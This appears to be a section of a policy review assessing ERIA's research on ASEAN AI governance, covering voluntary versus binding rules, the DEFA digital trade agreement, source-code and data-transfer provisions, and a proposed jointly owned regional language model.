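The paper offers two models, neither of which shows that voluntary commitments work without law. One is AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, which can help a company find a problem but can't force the company to fix it. The other is the EU's AI Pact, under which companies voluntarily promise to follow the AI Act's principles and meet its requirements for high-risk systems, so the content of their promises comes from a binding law. Elsewhere the paper praises IBM, Google and Microsoft for their fairness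 initiatives, but gives no evidence of how often companies use them or whether they reduce discrimination.

The same paper also recommends binding rules. It calls on ASEAN to help members "establish and improve AI legal frameworks" through technical assistance and shared knowledge. After describing cases of bias, it says policymakers should learn from them by "establishing appropriate regulations". It also calls for institutions that make sure algorithms can be explained and audited.

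The Dutch benefits scandal, which the paper uses to illustrate bias, is a good reason to want binding rules. A tax authority caused the harm by falsely accusing parents, so a voluntary code for technology companies would not have helped them. Isono and Prilliadi do not distinguish between companies and the state in this way.

Overall, ERIA's papers put voluntary guidance first. In 2023 the detailed proposals were about guidelines and company initiative, while the passages on law relied mostly on the word "appropriate" instead of giving specifics. In 2025 Prilliadi again asked for "flexible" frameworks, this time in DEFA, and his examples from other trade agreements were non-binding clauses. Rillo's remarks at the Jakarta roundtable in May 2026 suggest that ERIA has become more open to regulation. But neither the papers nor Rillo's remarks specify which uses of AI need a law, what penalties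 the law should carry or how a government would know it was ready for one.

### Should the states that are ready go first?

In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025), a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argues that states should pass enforceable rules once they have enough technical and administrative capacity. Trajano accepts that soft law made sense while member states were catching up, but argues that voluntary rules make legal disputes harder to settle and leave gaps that people can exploit, for instance by making deepfakes during elections.

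Trajano suggests that Singapore, which already has a cybersecurity law in effect, could set an example that helps other members align their own rules. This would get around ASEAN's lack of a parliament, because one government can act without waiting for the rest. Trajano also argues that binding rules would attract investment by making the region look trustworthy, but cites no evidence that they have done so elsewhere. Trajano acknowledges that light rules have helped Singapore compete and make agreements with other countries, which gives its government a reason to keep them.

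Trajano's brief wrongly criticises ASEAN for not mentioning AI in the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025. The Guide describes itself as originating from an action in that plan on AI governance and ethics.

Others want ASEAN itself to adopt some binding rules. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) calls for a regional regulation as a "safety net", because AI crosses borders and the least prepared countries can do little alone. Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* proposes combining voluntary guidelines with targeted binding measures.

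Defenders of voluntary guidance reply that ASEAN's members have too little in common for a single set of binding rules. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the voluntary approach lets every country take part and gives the less advanced ones time to catch up. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* also links the voluntary approach to differences in institutional capacity, though the council represents companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules. Chua and colleagues, who want the region to take AI safety more seriously, still recommend harmonising national approaches rather than imposing uniform ones.

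The Lowy commentary warns that without follow-through, the Guide could become irrelevant as members copy the EU, the United States or China. It recommends a regional review of how states apply the principles, and a national AI office in each country. ERIA's papers would be stronger with such a review, because it would show whether voluntary guidance was changing anything.

Events since then have not fully supported either side. When Trajano wrote, no member state had a dedicated AI law. Three months later Viet Nam passed one, although Trajano had considered Singapore the state that was ready. A government's wish to control the technology may matter as much as its readiness. The law also weakens the claim that guidance is the only workable choice for a middle-income country. It took effect less than three months after it passed, so legislation isn't always too slow. However, enforcing a law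 is harder than passing one, and Viet Nam's is still new.

The EU's postponement helps ERIA's case more. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it cited late technical standards and countries' slowness in appointing regulators. Isono and Prilliadi had raised concerns about both standards and regulators in 2023. Cambodia or Lao PDR would probably need much more time than the EU to put similar rules into effect.

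But the EU only delayed these duties, and the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people. Banning one clearly defined use takes far less technical capacity than checking every high-risk product. ASEAN states can also pass narrow laws. Trajano notes that the Philippines, which has no general AI law, required transparency about AI in election campaigns after deepfakes appeared. Such laws would address most of ERIA's concerns about cost and expertise, but its papers hardly discuss them.

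### Which risks ERIA covers

The case for voluntary rules also depends on which harms they are meant to prevent. The table compares the risks discussed in ERIA's two main papers with those in the expanded Guide.

| Risk | Isono and Prilliadi, 2023 | Prilliadi, 2025 | Expanded Guide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Discussed at length | Mentioned | Main risk |
| False output and disinformation | Discussed briefly | – | Main risk |
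| Deepfakes | Discussed briefly | – | Main risk |
| Privacy | Discussed briefly | Mentioned | Main risk |
| Copyright | Discussed briefly | – | Main risk |
| Job losses | Discussed at length | Mentioned | Systemic risk |
| Energy use | – | Discussed at length | Systemic risk |
| Help with weapons | – | – | Frontier risk |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | – | Cybersecurity in general | Frontier risk |
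| Loss of control and misalignment | – | – | Frontier risk |

The 2023 paper covers the everyday risks of generative AI well. Isono and Prilliadi explain that ChatGPT can give false answers, that a company may reuse what people type as training data, and that the output may reproduce copyrighted text. ASEAN's list of six generative AI risks, published three months later, is very similar.

Neither ERIA paper discusses the frontier risks. Isono and Prilliadi use "aligning" AI to mean making it fit ASEAN's values and languages, whereas the expanded Guide uses "misalignment" to mean a capable system pursuing goals that harm people. The omission is easier to excuse in the 2023 paper than in Prilliadi's paper of May 2025, which cites the expanded Guide, released four months earlier, but does not discuss its page on frontier risks. An economic institute may reasonably leave weapons to others, but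 Chua and colleagues list managing catastrophic risks among the areas where ASEAN's members need to work together more closely.

This omission makes voluntary rules look safer than they may be. A small firm can correct a chatbot's wrong answer and apologise to the customer, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm may be irreversible and fall on people who never used the product. The model's developer therefore has too little reason to pay for precautions. ASEAN governments would find it hard to regulate a developer on another continent, but they could set conditions for selling its models in their markets. ERIA comes closest to addressing this problem in one sentence of the 2023 paper, which urges governments to invest in monitoring what AI systems can do.

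## What regional cooperation does ERIA propose?

ERIA mainly proposes writing AI into DEFA, the regional agreement on digital trade. Its staff have also proposed easier movement of data between ASEAN members, common technical standards, and a language model that the members would own jointly. Governments signed DEFA, which covers AI, in November 2026 but had not published the text by then.

### DEFA is signed but unpublished

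DEFA sets common rules for cross-border payments, data transfers, cybersecurity, AI and other parts of digital trade. Talks ended in May 2026, and trade ministers from all eleven member states signed it in Metro Manila on 14 November. It replaces a 2019 e-commerce agreement and is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*).

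Singapore's trade ministry expects DEFA to enter into force 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Some members may take longer. During the talks, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that each country would need to approve the text domestically, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it.

DEFA's AI provisions are hard to check. A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), found no published text in any source it had consulted up to 15 November. The most specific description comes from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, and predates the final version. It describes provisions for cooperation and for sharing good practice that "lack binding obligations". The agreement is binding, but its AI provisions appear not to require any specific action.

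At the signing, labour groups criticised the secrecy, according to the Daily Tribune. In Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement*, civil society groups had asked during the talks for the public to be told what was in the agreement.

DEFA eases one problem with ASEAN's consensus rule. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that countries that are ready can start a project and let others join later. Members could use this approach to cooperate on AI without waiting for the least prepared.

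### What a non-binding AI clause does

In his May 2025 brief, Prilliadi asked DEFA negotiators to include "flexible, forward-looking" AI frameworks based on ethical principles and aligned with global standards. He offered three models, all with non-binding AI clauses: the UK–Australia trade agreement, the UK–Ukraine digital trade agreement and the Korea–Singapore digital partnership agreement. The UK–Australia clause covers cooperation on international standards and governance frameworks, while the other two focus on exchanging information, research and good practice.

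The Korea–Singapore clause is Article 14.28. According to the OECD's summary, the two governments recognise the benefits of adopting AI within internationally aligned frameworks. They promote cooperation on AI governance, consider international principles when making domestic policy, and share their experience. The OECD classes the article as "soft", meaning neither government can enforce it against the other.

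Suppose Korea began to require a Korean safety test for every imported AI system, even one that had passed an equivalent test in Singapore. Singapore could cite Article 14.28 and ask for talks, but it could not force Korea to accept its test by relying on that article. Korea also would not have to pass an AI law, or change one it already had. (Prilliadi's reference list gives the two countries' 2006 free trade agreement as the source for this model. They signed the digital agreement in November 2022, as described by Lee, in *Korea and Singapore Sign 'Digital Partnership Agreement'... Effective Early Next Year*.)

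Clauses like this are easy to sign and give officials a reason to keep meeting. They might also lead regulators to define terms the same way, which would help firms. But Prilliadi complains that national policies are fragmented, and a soft clause is a weak remedy for that because Viet Nam could keep its AI law and Singapore its voluntary frameworks, and both would still comply.

According to the OECD, Singapore was the only ASEAN member that had signed trade agreements with AI provisions by September 2025. It had signed five, all with soft provisions, including one with Australia that dates from 2020. Prilliadi could have used this agreement to test whether such provisions make it easier for a Singaporean firm to sell an AI product in Australia. Neither he nor the OECD reports an answer.

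### The brief's other recommendations

Prilliadi's other four recommendations do not depend on DEFA:

- **Skills:** ASEAN should work with its dialogue partners to train public and private employees and bring AI into curricula, with priority for underserved groups and less developed members.
- **Small firms:** member states should offer MSMEs training, grants, tax benefits and sandboxes.
- **Data:** ASEAN should promote datasets that reflect the region's cultures and languages, with Singapore's national language model programme and Thailand's ThaiLLM as examples.
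- **Energy:** ASEAN should offer fiscal incentives and strengthen public–private partnerships for green data centres and smart grids.

None of these proposals has a budget. The energy proposal is also addressed to the wrong body, since ASEAN collects no taxes and only its members could offer a tax break. The concern behind it is reasonable, because data centres used 7% of Singapore's electricity and Prilliadi cites a forecast of 12% by 2030. But he also reports more than US$50 billion of investment in AI-ready data centres across the region, half of it in Malaysia. Investors spending that much may not need subsidies, and a government could instead require new data centres to use clean power.

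None of the five recommendations would remove the trade barriers that the OECD's review identifies. Cambodia's average tariff on goods needed for AI, such as computing equipment, was over 10% in 2022, compared with 3.6% across ASEAN. On the OECD's index of restrictions on trade in services, ASEAN scores 0.45 for telecommunications, against an OECD average of 0.17. Most members also make it harder for foreign AI specialists to work there than the average OECD country does. For a Cambodian firm that wants to use AI, lower tariffs and easier visas would probably help more than a soft clause on AI governance.

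### When can a regulator look inside the software?

ERIA's most precise advice on DEFA concerns source code, the instructions that programmers write. Many trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition for selling in their market. These bans are meant to stop forced technology transfer, but a badly written one could also stop a regulator from examining an AI system it suspects of discrimination.

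Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025), in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, recommend keeping the ban and writing clear exceptions into it. The exceptions would let regulators see code before a high-risk product, such as a medical device, goes on sale, and afterwards in an investigation or court case. Regulators would have to protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Mahusin and Prilliadi also ask negotiators to ensure that any protection for algorithms does not hinder oversight, and to consider exempting public procurement.

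Existing agreements differ on these points. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, lets governments require changes to source code so that it complies with the law, but does not explicitly guarantee them access to it. The EU–Singapore agreement explicitly allows access before and after a product goes on sale. ASEAN member states also have their own rules. Indonesia, for example, requires suppliers of custom software for the public sector to hand over the code or place it with a third party.

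This advice matters for AI law because Viet Nam now requires official checks on some high-risk AI systems, and a broad ban without exceptions could limit what its inspectors may ask for. The civil society groups also wanted governments to keep the power to audit source code and algorithms, so they and ERIA's staff broadly agree on this point. When the text of DEFA appears, one of the first things to check will be whether it contains the exceptions.

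Access to code would still not be enough to inspect a language model. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns from data in training, and reading the code reveals little about them. Mahusin and Prilliadi do not discuss weights, but an inspector looking for bias would need to test the model itself and perhaps examine its training data.

### Moving training data across a border

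*Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications* (Watanabe, Ogura and Oikawa, 2025) compares the data rules of ten member states and proposes how DEFA should address them. Oikawa works at ERIA, and the other two work at the Nomura Research Institute in Japan. The paper covers data in general, but the same rules apply when a firm collects data to train an AI system.

Some of the differences concern what a firm may do inside a country. In Thailand, an online shop can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel without asking for consent, because it needs the address to fulfil the contract. In Myanmar, the same shop would have to ask, because consent is the only legal basis for processing personal data. Other differences concern transfers abroad. Laws often allow these only to places with equivalent protection, or under approved contract terms. Four member states also have some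 form of data localisation, which requires firms to store or process certain data at home.

An online shop in Viet Nam, for example, might want to use chat logs from 100,000 customers to train a customer-service chatbot on its parent company's computers in Singapore. Under the Vietnamese rules that Watanabe and colleagues described in January 2025, the shop would have needed equivalent data protection in Singapore, consent from each customer, and written consent from the data protection authority. It would also have had to keep the original data in Viet Nam.

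If 40,000 customers never reply, the chatbot can be trained only on data from the other 60,000. The shop pays for storage in Viet Nam as well as computing in Singapore. Removing names might avoid the need for consent, but a 2022 decree requires online services to store even non-personal user data in Viet Nam. Vietnamese customers also have a right to have their data deleted, so the parent company may have to promise by contract to honour such requests. It can easily delete a chat from a database, but this doesn't remove the chat's influence on a model already trained on it.

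A transfer in the other direction, from Singapore to Viet Nam, could be simpler because Singapore has introduced ASEAN's model contractual clauses. ASEAN endorsed these standard terms for firms' contracts in 2021, and a Singaporean shop could copy them into its contract for sending its logs to Viet Nam.

Watanabe and colleagues make three recommendations for DEFA:

1. **A public repository of data rules**, with a mechanism to keep it up to date. ERIA was already building one.
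2. **Minimum standards for personal data**, in line with the OECD's privacy guidelines, which ASEAN's own 2016 framework already follows. They also want limits on government access to data that companies hold, because every member state allows such access and none has explicit safeguards like those in the EU or the United States.
3. **Stricter limits on localisation and better interoperability**, including recognition of the model clauses in each country's law or guidelines.

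The Vietnamese shop could look up its obligations in the repository, which might save it a lawyer's fee, but all the conditions would still apply. Minimum standards could make a regulator more willing to approve the transfer. The third recommendation would help the shop most, provided Viet Nam accepted the model clauses instead of requiring case-by-case approval.

Watanabe and colleagues want DEFA's limits on localisation to follow the CPTPP rather than the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a broader trade agreement that includes ten ASEAN members. Both agreements forbid governments to require local computing facilities as a condition of doing business, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. The RCEP exception covers any measure a government "considers necessary", so the government largely decides for itself whether its measure qualifies. The CPTPP exception covers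 only restrictions no greater than the objective requires, and another government can dispute whether a restriction meets that test.

Copying the CPTPP's wording into DEFA may achieve less than Watanabe and colleagues hope. Viet Nam belongs to the CPTPP and still has some of the strictest localisation rules they describe, and they do not explain why the same wording would produce a different result in DEFA. They also infer the costs from the laws and do not measure them, so their paper cannot show whether a small firm would lose a few hundred dollars or enough to destroy its business case.

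The OECD agrees that Viet Nam, Indonesia and Brunei restrict data flows and that this is likely to hold back AI. But Watanabe and colleagues write that all ten states regulate transfers of personal data abroad, while the OECD reports that Cambodia, Lao PDR and Myanmar, the poorest members, have yet to regulate them. The two may count rules that apply to one sector differently, such as Cambodia's on credit reporting.

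Sector rules may also be the easiest place to start. In August 2025 Rillo called for common AI standards and sector-specific data rules, and Gan has since suggested that DEFA members could open data flows in particular sectors first, with safeguards for privacy and national security. For example, three countries could agree on how their hospitals share scans without also agreeing on rules for banks. Participants in ERIA's start-up roundtable wanted governments to harmonise regulation more broadly, which would help young firms more but require changes to more laws.

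Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, is likely to push in this direction. Its minister Josephine Teo has argued that overly burdensome data rules make it harder for small firms to expand, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption*.

### A language model owned by ASEAN

The most ambitious proposal is for member states to build a large language model together. It comes from *Building ASEAN's Voice in AI*, an opinion piece by ERIA research assistant Muhammad (2025). A shared research hub would develop the model, and an open "ASEAN Language Repository" would hold text and other data that each country contributed.

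Muhammad's case starts with language. ASEAN has about 700 million people and 1,200 regional languages, but developers train popular models mainly on internet content, 49.2% of which is in English. ChatGPT has confused Indonesian with Malay and struggled with the mix of languages many Indonesians use in conversation. Muhammad also cites a Singapore government report on 5,313 AI responses, which found bias in nearly half of the English responses and two-thirds of those in regional languages.

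These figures are a reason to improve training and testing in regional languages, but they do not show that a jointly owned model would do better, because Muhammad does not compare regional models with foreign ones. The high rate in English also suggests that the testers were trying to provoke bias, so bias may be less common in everyday use. Developers have since replaced the models of that period several times.

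The region already has its own language models. SEA-LION, from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, was trained on 980 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 102 billion for Viet Nam's PhoGPT and 50 billion for Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. SEA-LION covers several Southeast Asian languages and accepts open-source contributions. Muhammad objects that Singapore supplies most of the money, reportedly S$70 million for localised models, and most of the technical work.

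Muhammad suggests a consortium that would pool money and staff for a joint project, but gives no budget, contribution formula or governing body. If eleven members split S$70 million equally, each would pay about S$6.4 million, which is affordable for Indonesia but a serious expense for Timor-Leste. If richer members paid more, Singapore would probably pay much of the cost again. It would also supply many of the engineers, since the OECD counts 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers in Singapore, 0.5 in Malaysia and about 0.2 in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam.

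Muhammad draws a comparison with Europe, where the EU helps to fund multilingual models, but doesn't mention that the EU has a large common budget. Governing the model could be even harder than funding it, because eleven governments that decide by consensus would have to agree on which languages come first and how the model answers questions about their own politics. The shared language repository is the better half of the proposal because it avoids much of this difficulty. Each country could contribute when it was ready, and anyone could train on the result.

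The aim of "self-reliance" is also in tension with Muhammad's proposal that ASEAN work with Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and add Asian companies such as Alibaba and Naver. Doing so would spread the region's dependence across more suppliers without ending it.

In August 2026 Kaur argued for "strategic interdependence" and for smaller models. On this view, a state can have AI sovereignty while relying on others for some parts of the technology, as long as it keeps control where dependence would be most dangerous. Small models suit this approach because they cost less to train and can run on modest local hardware. A Lao ministry could adapt one to handle documents in Lao without waiting for ten other governments. Small models generally do worse on difficult tasks, however, so a ministry that needed a more capable one would again have to buy from abroad. Even so, Kaur's argument is the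 more realistic of the two for most member states.

### Who would carry the proposals out?

ASEAN already has several bodies and plans for AI. Its Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation is supposed to coordinate AI initiatives, while the Working Group on AI Governance deals with algorithmic transparency and generative AI. States can use the Responsible AI Roadmap to place themselves at one of three levels of policy maturity and find suggested steps for that level. ASEAN also plans an AI Safety Network, which neither Prilliadi's brief nor the OECD's chapter mentions.

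Prilliadi describes the committee, the working group and the Roadmap, then recommends DEFA as the way to harmonise policy, but does not explain how the four would work together. The ASEAN Guide came from the digital ministers, but trade ministers signed DEFA, so officials from different ministries could end up discussing the same AI standards in separate meetings. In a simple division of the work, the working group would draft standards, the safety network would test systems, and DEFA's trade officials would get governments to accept each other's results.

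Funding is also a problem. Prilliadi's references give the United States Agency for International Development as the Roadmap's publisher, and the US government closed that agency in 2025. A plan that relies on foreign aid can lose support for reasons unrelated to ASEAN.

ERIA's own practical work is smaller and mostly concerns one country at a time. It held a workshop in Lao PDR in December 2025, and in March 2026 it was working on a study of AI in Cambodia's trade. Both countries have more use for outside researchers than Singapore does. A study of one country's trade could provide information that the regional papers lack, such as how many firms use AI, what stops the others from using it, and how much a data rule or tariff costs them.
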